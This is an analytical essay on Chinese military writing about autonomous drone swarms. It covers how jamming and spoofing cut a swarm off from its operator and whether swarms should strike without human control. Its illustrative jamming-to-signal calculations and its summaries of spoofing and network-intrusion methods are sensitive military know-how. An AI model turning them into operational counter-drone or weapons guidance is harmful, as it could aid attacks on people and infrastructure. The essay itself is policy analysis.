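# Jamming, lost links and the case for autonomous drone swarms in Chinese military writing

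## What do PLA writers mean by swarms, lost links and human control?

A drone swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with one another, rather than many drones each flown by its own pilot. Writers in China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), expect swarms to play a large role in future wars. Some argue that a swarm must be able to finish its mission after the enemy cuts its radio contact with the people who launched it.

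Suppose that forty drones are flying towards a radar station on a defended coast, and their operator is following them on a screen from a ship far behind. The screen goes blank. The enemy may have shot the drones down or only jammed the radio link, and the operator cannot tell which. If the drones are still flying, they will turn back, wait, carry on without striking, or strike. The operator can no longer choose between these, call off the attack or correct a mistaken target. This raises the questions of how likely such a loss of contact is in a real war, and how much human control remains over a swarm that can continue without its operator.

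### Intelligentized warfare and what counts as a swarm

PLA theorists divide military history by "form of war", meaning the main technical attributes of an era's weapons and systems. This definition comes from *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare* (Ditter, 2025), a survey of Chinese writing on drones (UAVs, or uncrewed aerial vehicles) for the US research organization CNA. In this scheme, mechanized warfare was followed by informatized warfare, which relies on sensors and data networks, and then by intelligentized warfare, which is shaped by artificial intelligence (AI). Ditter reports that PLA analysts treat the arrival of the new era as settled but still argue about the systems, weapons and doctrine for fighting in it.

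The idea predates the present wave of AI. Kania (2017), in *Chinese Advances in Unmanned Systems and the Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, told a commission of the US Congress that the PLA wanted to move beyond informatization to "intelligentization", and that advances in swarm intelligence could allow "swarm warfare" against large American platforms such as aircraft carriers. Intelligentized warfare also includes systems that are not autonomous weapons, such as software that sorts radar images for a human commander.

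What turns a crowd of drones into a swarm is a point on which Chinese authors are fairly exact, at least when they stop to define it. Zhang and Wang (2021), in *当无人机拥有群体智能,会有怎样的作战优势?*, an article in the armed forces' newspaper PLA Daily on drones with collective intelligence, describe three arrangements:

- In a pseudo-swarm, people on the ground fly several drones separately. The drones exchange no information, and their only advantage is number.
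- In a centralized swarm, a ground command centre acts as the brain. The drones do not talk to each other; each takes its orders from the centre.
- In a distributed swarm there is no central controller. The drones share information among themselves and work out their cooperation from it.

Zhang and Wang's example of a pseudo-swarm comes from several hundred US Navy simulations in which eight drones attacked a ship with the Aegis air-defence system and an average of 2.8 got through. Ditter found what appears to be the same result in a 2022 article by other Chinese authors in the *Journal of Ordnance Equipment Engineering*, which cited it as proof that drone swarms "have the power to attack surface ships". By Zhang and Wang's definition, the eight drones were not a swarm, though there were too many of them for the defenders to allocate their fire well.

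Zhang and Wang write that if an enemy breaks the connection between the command centre and the drones in a centralized swarm, the whole swarm goes out of control and loses its ability to fight. Their example is the 2018 attack on a Russian air base in Syria, in which Russian forces captured six of thirteen fixed-wing drones and shot down the other seven. The case only partly supports their claim, because Russia used electronic warfare together with gunfire or missiles, and Zhang and Wang do not say how many drones failed because of a lost link. Chinese accounts also differ on who carried out the attack. Zhang and Wang name the Syrian opposition, while a 2022 article in the journal *Space Exploration*, which Ditter cites, names the Islamic State.

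Their example of a distributed swarm is also American, the release of 103 small drones from three F/A-18 fighters. They regard this type as the main direction of development and take its rules of behaviour from animals. As in a school of fish, each drone exchanges information with its neighbours until they all converge on a heading and formation. Pursuit is modelled on a wolf pack, with a lead drone that has better sensors tracking the target and the rest following it. To avoid collisions, software steers each drone away, as if by a repelling force, when another drone or an obstacle gets too close. The first two rules need radio traffic between drones or a substitute, such as cameras that watch neighbouring drones.

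Wu Minwen, a PLA senior colonel and professor at the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), emphasizes other aspects of swarms. In Ditter's summary, Wu credits them with scale, a mixed composition that commanders can fit to the mission, and "algorithmization", by which he means using algorithms and microprocessors to process large amounts of information. Wu warns that an opponent could decipher those algorithms, and he recommends separate encryption for different subgroups of a large swarm. His warning concerns an enemy reading or imitating the swarm's signals rather than blocking them.

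### Three links, and the one that "link-independent" refers to

Electromagnetic denial is interference that stops an opponent from communicating, navigating or sensing by radio. Its two main forms are jamming, which drowns out a signal with stronger noise, and spoofing, which feeds the receiver a false signal that it accepts as genuine. A swarm can depend on radio in three ways, and an enemy can attack each separately.

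| Radio dependency | What it carries | What the swarm loses without it | Does a "link-independent" swarm do without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator link | Orders to the swarm; positions, video and status back | Direction by a human during the flight | Yes |
| Inter-drone link | Positions, sightings and the division of tasks among the drones | Coordination, unless the drones have another way to follow one another | Not necessarily |
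| Satellite navigation | One-way signals from which each drone computes its position and the time | Knowledge of where it is, unless it has another way to find out | Not necessarily |

Link-independent autonomy therefore means only the ability to continue a mission after losing the operator link. A swarm with this ability may still lose coordination if jamming disrupts communication between the drones. It may also stay coordinated but fly to the wrong place if someone spoofs its satellite navigation.

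Chinese specialists in defence against swarms distinguish between these targets. The technical articles that Ditter summarizes list the navigation system, the remote-control connection, the telemetry (the status reports that a drone sends back) and the payload as separate things to disrupt. In a scheme published in the *Journal of the China Academy of Electronics and Information Technology* in May 2024, Xie Weipeng and two co-authors would use electronic warfare between 200 and 50 kilometres from the defended target to interfere with communications both between the swarm and its ground stations and among the drones. A 2023 article in an artillery journal described the expected effect: "When communication is blocked, the function of the swarm is limited or even useless." The article was about other countries' swarms, but the same holds for Chinese ones. Any case for autonomy that deals only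 with the operator link is therefore incomplete, because jamming can also disrupt communications among the drones.

### In, on and outside the loop

In a 2018 article in *China Military Science*, a leading PLA theory journal, Li Jiafu classified drone operations by how much a human does. The China Aerospace Studies Institute (CASI), a US Air Force think tank, summarized the article in April 2025. With the human *in* the loop, a person operates the drone, and autonomy is lowest. With the human *on* the loop, the drone carries out the task while a person supervises and can intervene. With the human *outside* the loop, autonomy is highest, and the person takes no part after giving the order. Li also made a claim about jamming that forms part of the wider PLA case for swarms that need no operator.

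Even in "outside the loop", the last of Li's categories, a person gives the initial order, so the machine does not start a war by itself. Once it is under way, nobody steers or stops it, and any human control has to come before launch.

These categories also do not correspond to the kinds of swarm. A distributed swarm can divide tasks among its drones and still wait for a human to approve each strike. A single loitering munition that searches for radar emissions is not a swarm, but it may have no human in or on the loop after launch. When Chinese authors praise a swarm for being "autonomous", they may mean only that the drones keep formation without a pilot for each.

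A lost link can change a swarm's category, because supervision needs a connection. If the operator of the forty drones is on the loop, watching and able to call off the attack, that power ends when the link fails. If the swarm then flies on to strike, it has moved from "on the loop" to "outside the loop" in mid-flight, with no change to its software. The link-loss rule, set in advance, determines whether the swarm returns, waits, continues without striking, or strikes. Two swarms with identical hardware and supervision can therefore belong in different categories in wartime because their link-loss rules differ, so a label such as "human on the loop" is incomplete without the rule.

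It also matters which task the machine has taken over. Finding a route and choosing a target are both forms of autonomy, but the consequences of error are very different. A swarm that loses contact may find its own way home even if nobody has decided to trust it with weapons.

In 2023, Hua Ji described three stages of development that lead from human operation to autonomous operation by machines. Unlike Li's categories, which can exist side by side in one force, these stages imply a progression towards autonomy. The forecast may prove right, but it is not evidence that PLA commanders have agreed to the last stage or that Chinese industry can build the machines it requires.

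Other PLA authors plan for something much closer to ordinary command. In a 2022 article in the journal *Command, Control, and Simulation*, described by Ditter, Yue Lijun, Wang Fan and Zhao Chaoxian imagine a command ship that directs aerial, surface and underwater drones during a landing. The drones send images and signals back to the ship, which combines them into one picture, so the design depends heavily on working links. Specialists at the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences wrote in 2024 that autonomous uncrewed platforms had become the preferred kind of battlefield equipment, but cautioned that the platforms were not ready to replace most soldiers.

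### How much weight each source carries

A claim that "China plans" something can rest on a government white paper or on a magazine article from an arms manufacturer. These sources differ greatly in authority, and the material falls roughly into three levels.

The most authoritative texts are the government's defence white papers and the *Science of Military Strategy*. The Academy of Military Science's strategy department produced the 2013 edition of the latter, in which, as Kania noted, PLA strategists described a trend towards "unmanned, intangible, silent warfare". These texts show what the institution is willing to endorse, but they tend to be general.

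*China Military Science* and PLA Daily rank below them. Both print signed articles, and an article by one colonel does not bind the high command, though publication there gives it some authority. The Washington Times (2026) reported CASI's judgement that a September 2025 PLA Daily article on the future of air warfare had "the imprimatur of orthodoxy". Its author, Chai Shan, wrote that air warfare would inevitably become intelligentized. The Washington Times described the article as an internal Chinese military report, although the PLA had published it in its own newspaper. Li Jiafu's classification and Zhang and Wang's typology also belong at this level, as respectable PLA opinion but not doctrine.

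Technical journals, patents and state television rank lowest as evidence of policy, though the journals are often the best evidence of how something works. The writers' interests also matter. The state arms maker NORINCO sponsors *Weapon*, the magazine in which writers called China's swarm progress "quite encouraging" compared with America's. Researchers writing in NUDT's journal in 2020 said Chinese work on drone swarms was still "in the theoretical research stage". The same year, an institute at Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics described a state electronics company's tests of a ground vehicle that could launch 48 fixed-wing drones. Both statements can be true, since a launch test gives little evidence of whether the drones can fight as a group. When state television showed a launcher for up to 200 drones in May 2021, Senior Colonel Wang Mingliang of the Air Force Command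 College called the test an important step towards a "true swarm", which implies that the PLA did not yet have one.

In January 2026 Chinese state television reported that one soldier had controlled more than 200 fixed-wing drones. This account comes from DroneXL (2026), a trade outlet that drew on the Indian broadcaster NDTV, which in turn drew on the *South China Morning Post*'s coverage of the programme. Xiang Xiaojia, a researcher at NUDT, the institution that developed the system, said in the programme that the drones use "an autonomous anti-jamming algorithm" and can plan their own paths when jammed. Xiang's statement is about path planning, not about choosing targets without an operator. According to DroneXL, the drones switch between reconnaissance, decoy and strike roles by communicating with each other, so they would still need their inter-drone links.

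Foreign analysts' accounts are a separate kind of source, because the analysts choose what to translate and what to stress. Ditter drew on PLA professional journals, defence-industry journals and party-controlled media, along with some discussions with PLA analysts. Kania warned in 2017 that open sources on Chinese systems are of uncertain accuracy and limited coverage. This report relies on CASI's summary of Li Jiafu's article, which is good evidence of his categories but weaker evidence of how widely PLA officers share them.

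CASI's most important finding is that, in the most authoritative texts, PLA authors praise unmanned warfare but do not discuss the autonomy it would need. The arguments for machines that act without an operator come from less authoritative texts. The high command may be undecided, it may have decided and kept the decision secret, or it may regard the subject as too technical for a strategy book. The omission alone doesn't favour any of these explanations, and the most authoritative texts cannot be cited as either approving or banning swarms that strike without an operator.

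In November 2025, after CASI's study, China's State Council Information Office published the white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda*, the white paper repeats Beijing's position that military AI systems "must remain under human control at all times". A human in the loop would meet that standard, and so would a human on the loop while the operator link works. If the operator loses the link to the forty drones, whether they still meet it depends on whether an order given before take-off counts as control.

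## How do jamming and spoofing separate a swarm from its operator?

A radio link fails when the receiver can no longer pick out the wanted signal from everything else that reaches its antenna. A defender can cut the forty drones off from their ship by sending enough noise to their receivers on the right frequency, without damaging the drones or disabling the ship's transmitter. The amount of noise needed depends mainly on distance.

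### Why the operator link usually fails first

In open space a radio signal spreads out as it travels, so the power arriving at a receiver falls with the square of the distance. At twice the range, a quarter of the power arrives. In the U.S. Air Force Academy's *Electronic Warfare*, a set of lecture slides, students apply this rule to the radio and to the jammer and then divide one result by the other. The wavelength and the receiving antenna's gain (how much it strengthens signals from a given direction) appear in both and cancel out. If the sender and the jammer also have equal antenna gains and use the same bandwidth, what remains is

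J/S = (Pj / Ps) × (ds / dj)²

J/S is the jamming-to-signal ratio at the drone. Pj and Ps are the powers of the jammer and the sender, ds is the distance from the sender to the drone, and dj is the distance from the jammer to the drone. Engineers usually give the ratio in decibels (dB), calculated as ten times its base-10 logarithm. At 0 dB the two signals are equally strong, and at 30 dB the jamming is a thousand times stronger. A negative value usually means that the jamming is ineffective, according to Warrington's *Jamming Efficacy of Communications Links* (2022), an article for electronic-warfare officers.

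Suppose a 100-watt jammer is 5 kilometres from one of the forty drones. The figures below are illustrative and do not describe any real weapon.

| Who is sending to the drone | Power | Distance from the drone | J/S | In decibels | Stronger signal at the drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 10 W | 50 km | 1,000 | 30 dB | Jammer |
| Neighbouring drone, close formation | 1 W | 200 m | 0.16 | −8 dB | Neighbour |
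| Neighbouring drone, dispersed formation | 1 W | 2 km | 16 | 12 dB | Jammer |

The operator transmits with ten times the power of a neighbouring drone, but from 250 times as far away when the drones fly in close formation, and the formula squares the distance. Warrington uses "parity distance" for the greatest range at which a sender still matches the jammer. Here it is 500 metres for a neighbouring drone and about 1.6 kilometres for the operator. To match the jammer, the operator would have to be closer to the drone than the jammer is.

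The same formula gives the order in which the links fail during an attack. Suppose the drones fly straight from the ship to a jammer 55 kilometres away, high enough to stay in line of sight of both. The jamming becomes stronger than the operator's signal after about 13 kilometres, when the drones are still 42 kilometres from the jammer. Drones 200 metres apart can receive each other's signals until they are about 2 kilometres from the jammer. The swarm therefore flies some 40 kilometres without an operator but still able to coordinate, and link-independent autonomy would matter most on this stretch. If the drones fly 2 kilometres apart, they lose contact with each other 20 kilometres from the jammer.

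Spacing therefore involves a trade-off. A commander may want to disperse a swarm to search a wider area, or so that one burst of fire cannot hit several drones, but ten times the spacing makes the jamming a hundred times stronger relative to the neighbour's signal. In *Deployment and Networking Methods of UAV Swarm in Jamming Environments*, Han, Liu and colleagues (2022) let simulated drones choose their own positions to collect more data while avoiding jamming, and form sub-networks as they went. The lead author works at NUDT, the PLA university where Wu Minwen teaches. The simulation suggests that a swarm could manage the trade-off to some extent, though it is not a flight test.

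### Where the simple formula misleads

The example assumes a link fails once the jamming is as strong as the signal, but many receivers tolerate more jamming than that. In one of the Air Force Academy's exercises, a missile-guidance radio works until its signal falls to 6 per cent of the jamming, a J/S of about 17. A drone with such a receiver could barely receive its neighbour's signal from 2 kilometres away, at a J/S of 16, but would still lose the operator's.

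A jammer that has to cover a band ten times as wide as the link wastes nine-tenths of its power, which is one reason radios hop between frequencies. In the example, this would lower the operator's J/S from 30 dB to 20 dB, which is still far too high for an ordinary receiver.

Distance matters even more near the ground. In Warrington's model, the signal bounces off the earth and its power falls with the fourth power of distance. In his worked case, the signal from a jammer 4 kilometres from a receiver is about 3 dB stronger than the signal from a friendly radio 3 kilometres away. The friendly radio would have to be 2.5 kilometres away to match the jammer. That distance shrinks to 1.9 kilometres if the jammer moves to within 3 kilometres, and grows to 3.1 if the jammer withdraws to 5, at which point the link works again. Warrington's radios have whip antennas close to the ground, so his figures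 are a better guide to a ground station or a drone flying just above the surface than to a drone at high altitude.

A link can also fail in only one direction. Warrington ranks this as the jammer's second-best result, after complete silence. Radio at these frequencies needs a line of sight, and a jammer on the coast may be below the ship's horizon while the drones are in view of both. The jammer's noise then drowns out the ship's commands at the drones, but the drones' video still reaches the ship. The operator would see the swarm continue but be unable to stop it.

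### What Chinese laboratories have measured

For *Research on In-Band Continuous Wave Electromagnetic Interference Effect of Unmanned Aerial Vehicle*, Chinese researchers injected increasingly strong interference directly into the data-link equipment of one type of drone. The receiver had automatic gain control, a circuit that reduces amplification when the input is strong, so a strong jamming signal caused it to turn down the wanted signal as well. Errors increased until the receiver lost its lock on the link. Two interfering tones inside the band broke the link even though each was weaker than a single tone would have had to be. A defender might therefore be able to use several modest jammers instead of one powerful one, though a bench injection test cannot establish that this would work in the field.

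In *Electromagnetic radiation effects on dynamic datalink of UAV*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) irradiated a data link while varying the strength of its working signal, as happens when a drone flies nearer to or farther from its station. The link's sensitivity changed with the strength of that signal, consistent with the J/S formula. Under normal working conditions, interference inside the link's own band disturbed it at a field strength below 1 volt per metre. Errors built up fairly gradually, and the command uplink was still working when they reached the permitted maximum. Interference on a neighbouring frequency had to be stronger to disturb the link, but the link then failed suddenly. The amount of warning an operator gets may therefore depend on the frequency of the interference.

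These tests come from a specialist laboratory in Shijiazhuang. Wang, Ma and Chen (2022), in *Electromagnetic Energy Coupling Path and Protection Method of UAV Datalink*, place a laboratory of the same name at the Army Engineering University, a PLA institution. Zhang, Chen and Zhao (2025), in *Study on the law of single-tone interference effect*, start from the premise that battlefield interference frequently makes drone links lose frame synchronization, so the receiver no longer knows where each block of data begins. At least some military engineers therefore treat loss of contact as a routine technical problem, which is a weaker claim than saying an enemy will keep a whole swarm out of contact for an entire mission.

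### Spoofing gives the swarm something false to act on

Jamming blocks information, while spoofing supplies false information. Spoofing can be more dangerous for an autonomous swarm. When a drone's receiver is jammed, the drone can detect that valid messages have stopped and apply its link-loss rule. If a false signal is convincing enough, the drone has no reason to apply any rule and continues as if everything were normal.

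Jamming and spoofing can both disrupt satellite navigation. The satellites are some 20,000 kilometres away, so a nearby jammer can overpower their signals. In a review of ways to protect drones' satellite navigation, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) report that interference can make a drone lose its position, which is typical of jamming, or leave its planned route, which is typical of spoofing. *Secure communication technologies for UAV swarm* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes one method in which an attacker transmits false signals from several antennas to lead the drone to coordinates of the attacker's choosing. Dai works for the 29th Research Institute of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned defence electronics company.

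Dai and colleagues also list attacks on the messages within a swarm. An intruder can copy a legitimate drone's credentials to join the network, alter messages in transit, or record a genuine message and resend it later. Jamming can make such attacks easier, because a link behaving abnormally may expose other weaknesses. These attacks take more skill than jamming, since the attacker has to imitate the right format and get past any encryption or authentication.

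An operator with a working link may notice that the coastline in the video does not match the position on the map. If the link is lost, the swarm has to detect the mismatch itself, for instance by comparing camera images with navigation data. A distributed swarm may also spread the error, since its drones base their movements on what their neighbours report. Losing the operator makes spoofing harder to catch, and autonomy does not fix this unless it includes a way of checking the data.

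### What an ordinary drone does when contact ends

Commercial quadrotors usually have a fail-safe routine for a lost signal. If no valid command arrives for a few seconds, the drone returns to its take-off point, hovers or lands, depending on its settings. A fixed-wing drone cannot hover, so it typically circles or flies home. Manufacturers designed these routines mainly for accidents, such as a hill blocking the signal or a flat battery in the operator's controller, and assumed that the rest of the drone would still work.

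A drone that loses its command link may be unable to fly home, because it needs to know where it is and a defender who jams the link may also be jamming satellite navigation. The drone may then land where it is or drift with the wind. If someone is spoofing its position, it may fly in the wrong direction. Even when the drone does return home, the defender has stopped the attack without firing a shot. A default that is safe for a hobbyist is therefore a weakness in a weapon, which explains much of the military interest in drones that continue their mission after losing the link.

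The effect on the rest of the swarm depends on its network. In what Dai and colleagues call a star network, which resembles Zhang and Wang's centralized swarm, jamming the link to the ground station also cuts the drones off from each other, however close together they fly. In a mesh network, the drones link directly to each other, as in a distributed swarm, so the close formation in the worked example could still coordinate. Some swarms fall between these two types. Each group has a lead drone that communicates with the ground, and losing that drone isolates the group.

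The authors define a fully autonomous mode in which a swarm makes decisions and carries out tasks with no ground control station. They pair it with a mesh network and note that this requires more onboard computing and more complex control. They also write that severe interference, as on a battlefield, could block the usual communications for both coordination and control, and that there is not enough research on completing missions in such conditions. This admission is somewhat more credible because the team's leader is an engineer at a defence electronics firm, which has an incentive to advertise progress.

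### Interference that more autonomy does not cure

A swarm can also fail while every radio link works. *Interference management for UAV swarms* (Zhao, Tong and colleagues, 2025) divides interference into electromagnetic interference, sensing errors and environmental change. The review deals mainly with civilian uses such as mapping and delivery. Sensing errors include late data and conflicts between sensors. Environmental change covers weather and terrain, which can blur an image or hide a target.

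The authors stress that these problems combine. If interference delays a message by one second, a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour is 28 metres from the position it reported. Its neighbours may then disagree about where a target is, even if every camera works. Zhao and colleagues' table of countermeasures also includes forged targets, which increase misidentification. A swarm that can fly on without its operator is still exposed to all these problems, and it no longer has someone who might notice them.

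The review also shows that the threat varies with the type of aircraft. The smallest drones use the 2.4 and 5.8 gigahertz bands, where Wi-Fi is a common source of interference. Fixed-wing drones face radar interference, jamming and deception, while large long-endurance drones can lose their satellite links. A result from a small quadrotor therefore does not necessarily apply to the fixed-wing swarms in Chinese military demonstrations.

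Powerful electromagnetic pulses disrupt a drone differently from jamming and spoofing. *Development of Counter-UAS Technologies in Low-Altitude Airspace*, by Sun, Li and colleagues, classes jamming and navigation spoofing as attacks on information, and microwaves as physical attacks, along with lasers, nets and collisions. In a 2026 trial described in *Investigation on the effect mechanism of ultra-wideband electromagnetic pulse on UAV swarms*, Wang, Chen and Zhao exposed three quadrotors flying as a swarm to very short pulses that cover a wide range of frequencies. The field strength ranged from 38.2 to 93.6 kilovolts per metre, and the pulses came 1 to 100 times a second. The team also built a computer model of the airframe, antennas and internal cables to find out how the energy entered the drones.

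They observed three effects:

- a brief disturbance of the radio link
- false data from the obstacle-avoidance sensors
- errors in the magnetic compass

The threshold for each effect depended on both field strength and pulse rate, so no single figure marks the point where the swarm fails. The energy entered mainly through the "back door", meaning cables and other parts not meant to receive radio. The most sensitive path was the ribbon cable to the gimbal, the mount that steadies the camera. Shorter pulses induced higher voltages in that cable. The data link's own cable was the main path only below 600 megahertz.

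Even the weakest field in this trial was more than 38,000 times the 1 volt per metre that disturbed a data link in the 2020 test. The comparison is rough, because the trial figure is the peak of a very short pulse, the 2020 figure is for a continuous signal, and the equipment differed. It still suggests why a defender who wants only to cut the operator link would choose jamming, and why a pulse weapon has to be very powerful or very close to its target. *Research progress on microwave effects of unmanned aerial vehicles*, a review of such work, reports that thresholds vary with the model of drone and its attitude in flight.

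In the trial, the link disturbance was brief, and the sensor faults had more effect on what the drones did next. False sensor data triggered the flight controller's protective routines, and the final effect depended partly on how those routines were written. Wang and colleagues warn that the failure of one drone's key functions can destroy coordination and collision avoidance across a swarm. The trial used three quadrotors, too few to show how far such a failure would spread among forty or two hundred drones, but removing the operator link would not prevent this kind of failure.

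## What is the PLA argument for swarms that need no operator link?

A defender near the target can usually cut off an operator far behind the drones, as the worked example showed. Some PLA writers conclude that a swarm should not need its operator after take-off. They make the case in pieces, in newspapers, journals and engineering papers, and no single author sets it out in full. Put together, the pieces form an argument in four steps:

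1. A capable enemy will contest the electromagnetic spectrum.
2. The operator link will fail at the decisive moment.
3. A swarm that depends on that link will then fail too.
4. So a swarm must be able to finish its mission alone.

The claim that an enemy will contest the spectrum is the least controversial. In April 2024 the South China Morning Post reported on Chinese military researchers who counted "electromagnetic space" among the new frontiers of military struggle. China's own plans provide more concrete support. Ditter found that Chinese specialists divide defence against swarms into detection, "soft kill" (disabling drones without destroying them, for example by jamming), hard destruction and camouflage. People who plan to jam an enemy's swarms have good reason to expect the enemy to jam theirs. The likely enemy is also capable, since Ditter's central finding is that the PLA is developing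 swarms for an invasion or blockade of Taiwan, where it could face American forces.

PLA authors mostly assume that the link will fail at the decisive moment. Zhang and Wang describe what happens when the connection to a centralized swarm breaks, but they do not estimate how often it would. The J/S formula partly supports the assumption, because a jammer beside the target would disrupt the link most just before the strike. But the formula cannot show that the enemy will have a working jammer there, or that the attackers will not have destroyed it first.

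Zhang and Wang state outright that a centralized swarm fails when it loses its link. The case for a swarm that completes its attack without an operator also depends on several assumptions they leave unstated. The drones must still be able to navigate, recognize the target without help and, in most designs, communicate with each other. There must be no better radio, relay aircraft or change of route that would keep the operator in touch. Finally, turning back must count as a failure, which depends on how important the commander judges the attack to be.

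### What "finish alone" can mean

The conclusion has a weak and a strong version. In the weak version, the drones hold formation, keep searching and divide up tasks during short losses of contact, but the operator still makes the important decisions. In the strong version, the drones find, select and attack a target with no contact at all. In practice, the two versions differ in whether a person can still reach the swarm after it finds a target and before it hits it.

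The length of the gap matters a great deal. In ten seconds, a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 280 metres, and little is likely to change. The forty drones in the earlier example flew some 40 kilometres without their operator while still in touch with each other. At the same speed, that takes 24 minutes, long enough for a ship to move several kilometres or a ceasefire to begin.

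The weak version therefore depends on the jammer leaving openings, such as a pause, a frequency it does not cover, or a place its signal does not reach. If the jamming is continuous all the way to the target, the link does not return before impact. A swarm built only for short interruptions then has to turn back or wait, and its commander still faces the choice that the strong version was meant to settle.

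### The American origin of the idea

Li Jiafu clearly stated the weak version of this argument in the 2018 *China Military Science* article that describes three degrees of human control. According to CASI, Li wrote that a swarm needs only a small window of spectrum to communicate and can coordinate autonomously in the periods between. Li cited American research in support.

Chinese researchers had long followed American work on swarms. Chen Jinping and Xu Mingjing, two Taiwanese officers who studied the PLA's swarm literature, trace the concept to US military thinking of the late 1990s, which they say deeply influenced Chinese research. Kania's *Swarms at War*, published in China Brief in 2017, describes close Chinese attention to the projects of DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. The state electronics company CETC flew 67 fixed-wing drones together in November 2016 and 119 in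 June 2017, slightly more than the 103 that American fighters had released. Kania thought the Chinese tests seemed to be deliberately following American ones with larger numbers of drones. But the number of drones is the easiest part of a test to copy, and neither total shows how the drones would behave under jamming.

DARPA was working on that problem through its Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE) programme. In November 2018 it announced the results of trials at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, reported in Defense One's *The US Military's Drone Swarm Strategy Just Passed a Key Test*. Six real drones and 24 simulated ones flew a strike mission while their communications and satellite navigation were under heavy electronic attack. They had to work together, navigate without GPS, find and hit their assigned targets, cope with unexpected obstacles and defending aircraft, and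 take in mission information from a human commander. DARPA said that they managed this "with minimal communication". Because most of the drones were simulated, the trial was a better test of the planning algorithms than of radio links under jamming.

The technique was to look for small unjammed parts of the spectrum and send short bursts of essential data through them, which is almost exactly Li's small window. There is no evidence that Li was citing this trial, which took place late in the year his article appeared, but the CODE programme had been running since 2014. Chinese specialists knew of the trial by 2024, when Zhao, Yu and colleagues listed it among foreign swarm trials in *Review on current status and technology method of unmanned swarm test evaluation* and noted that it dealt with complex or high-intensity interference.

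A brief gap in the jamming may be long enough to send a short message but not an image. Suppose a drone can exchange 10,000 bits a second for half a second before the jamming returns. Those 5,000 bits would be enough to receive an order to abort or to report the coordinates of several possible targets. A small still image of 50 kilobytes contains 400,000 bits and would need eighty such gaps. The operator could therefore stop the attack but might have little information for deciding whether to do so.

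Defense One raised the same doubt about CODE. It said US policy required a human to be at least on the loop for decisions to kill, and that even sporadic contact would help meet that requirement, "but only minimally". It doubted that a drone with so little bandwidth could send back enough for an informed decision. The objection applies equally to Li's version, because a link could satisfy a rule about human supervision and still carry too little data for the operator to judge what the swarm has found.

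### The Chinese texts in order of date

The PLA had a term for weapons that attack on their own well before anyone connected the idea to jammed swarms. Kania quotes the PLA's 2011 dictionary of military terms, which defines intelligent weapons as ones that use AI to pursue, detect and destroy enemy targets autonomously. The definition does not mention a lost operator link.

The first official spending that Kania records went towards maintaining links. In August 2016 the Equipment Development Department of the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, issued guidelines for funding early research. The topics for "bee swarm" drones included self-organizing networks, positioning, swarm monitoring and control, and protecting the swarm's network from jamming. The inclusion of monitoring and control suggests that the PLA had not decided to do without operators. The guidelines therefore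 fit the weak version of the argument, although funding early research does not commit the PLA to a way of fighting.

Chen and Xu cite a 2017 article on the PLA's news website by Yan Qingfeng and Yang Jianming, and a 2019 article in a missile journal, for the view that aircraft will need to sense and understand their surroundings by themselves. They say this is because the future battlefield will involve complex information, intense opposition and changing missions. Jamming would be part of such a battlefield, but they do not single it out in this passage.

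A year after Li's 2018 article, Luo, Wu and Wang (2019) of the PLA's Unit 66133 went further than Li about what a swarm should do. In *无人机蜂群作战的几点思考* ("Some thoughts on drone swarm operations"), they wrote that a swarm can carry out its battle plan autonomously, select targets precisely, divide up the attack, match munitions to targets and jam the enemy, and that it fights "autonomously" according to prior programming. This amounts to the strong version's conclusion, but their reasons were quite different from Li's. They argued from the advantages of large numbers, low cost and surprise.

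Luo and colleagues give one reason to think a jammed swarm could succeed. They argue that a swarm can continue its mission after losing some of its drones because it has no centre and depends on no particular drone. This holds against gunfire, which removes drones one at a time, but jamming can affect all of them at once, and having no centre does not help if no drone can receive its neighbours' signals. Luo and colleagues also put the average price of a small swarm drone at between $1,000 and $10,000, so forty would cost between $40,000 and $400,000, far less than a defended radar station. A commander who compares only those costs has little reason to bring the drones home.

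Other military researchers were studying how to break up a swarm's coordination by interference. Liu, He and colleagues (2019), from the Army Engineering University, the Naval Command College, the Academy of Military Sciences and a civilian university, wrote *无人机“蜂群”的蜂拥涌现行为识别与抑制机理*, a paper on recognizing and suppressing flocking in drone swarms. They treated flocking as an emergent behaviour, an order that appears in the group because each member follows simple rules about its neighbours. They measured it with an f-divergence, a type of formula for how far one probability distribution departs from another. They then modelled the point at which interference makes the control of the flock fail, and ran simulations with different strengths and timings of interference.

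In the paper, researchers at PLA institutions looked for ways to defeat an enemy's swarm by stopping its drones from coordinating. An opponent can do the same to the PLA's swarms, so the paper bears directly on the assumption that drones will still coordinate after they lose the operator. Its results come from simulations, which are weaker evidence than flight tests.

Chen Yugong wrote in 2020 about autonomous cooperation within swarms. Both versions require such cooperation, but it does not support one over the other, because drones that cooperate may still wait for a person's approval.

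Zhang and Wang's 2021 PLA Daily article is the strongest source for the claim that a swarm that depends on a link fails when it loses that link. They illustrate this weakness with the Syrian attack and an American trial in November 2020, in which software on the ground directed Avenger drones as a swarm for about two hours. They say the trial made existing drones more flexible, so their objection is to the centralized design rather than to any failure during the trial.

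Zhang and Wang propose a distributed swarm as the remedy, but they leave open whether a person should still supervise it. They call information exchange between drones a *necessary* condition for collective intelligence, so the swarm can lose its operator link but not all the links between its drones. Near the end of the article, they predict that intelligent swarms will form a closed loop of reconnaissance, countermeasures, strike and assessment. Such a loop could operate without a human, but many armed forces also use "closed loop" for systems that include one. Zhang and Wang do not say which they mean, so the article supports the strong version of the argument only if the reader assumes that the loop has no human in it.

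In PLA Daily in February 2024, Gao Kai and Jun Tan returned to the problem of interference. CASI cites them for the idea of moving tasks from drones in badly affected areas to others where communications are less degraded. This is a version of the weak argument, but instead of waiting for usable spectrum, as Li's drones do, a drone passes its task to one that already has it. The method requires interference to be uneven across the swarm and some way to tell the second drone what to do. A widely spread swarm could meet the first condition, but one bunched around a single target would gain little because all its drones would be about the same distance from the jammer.

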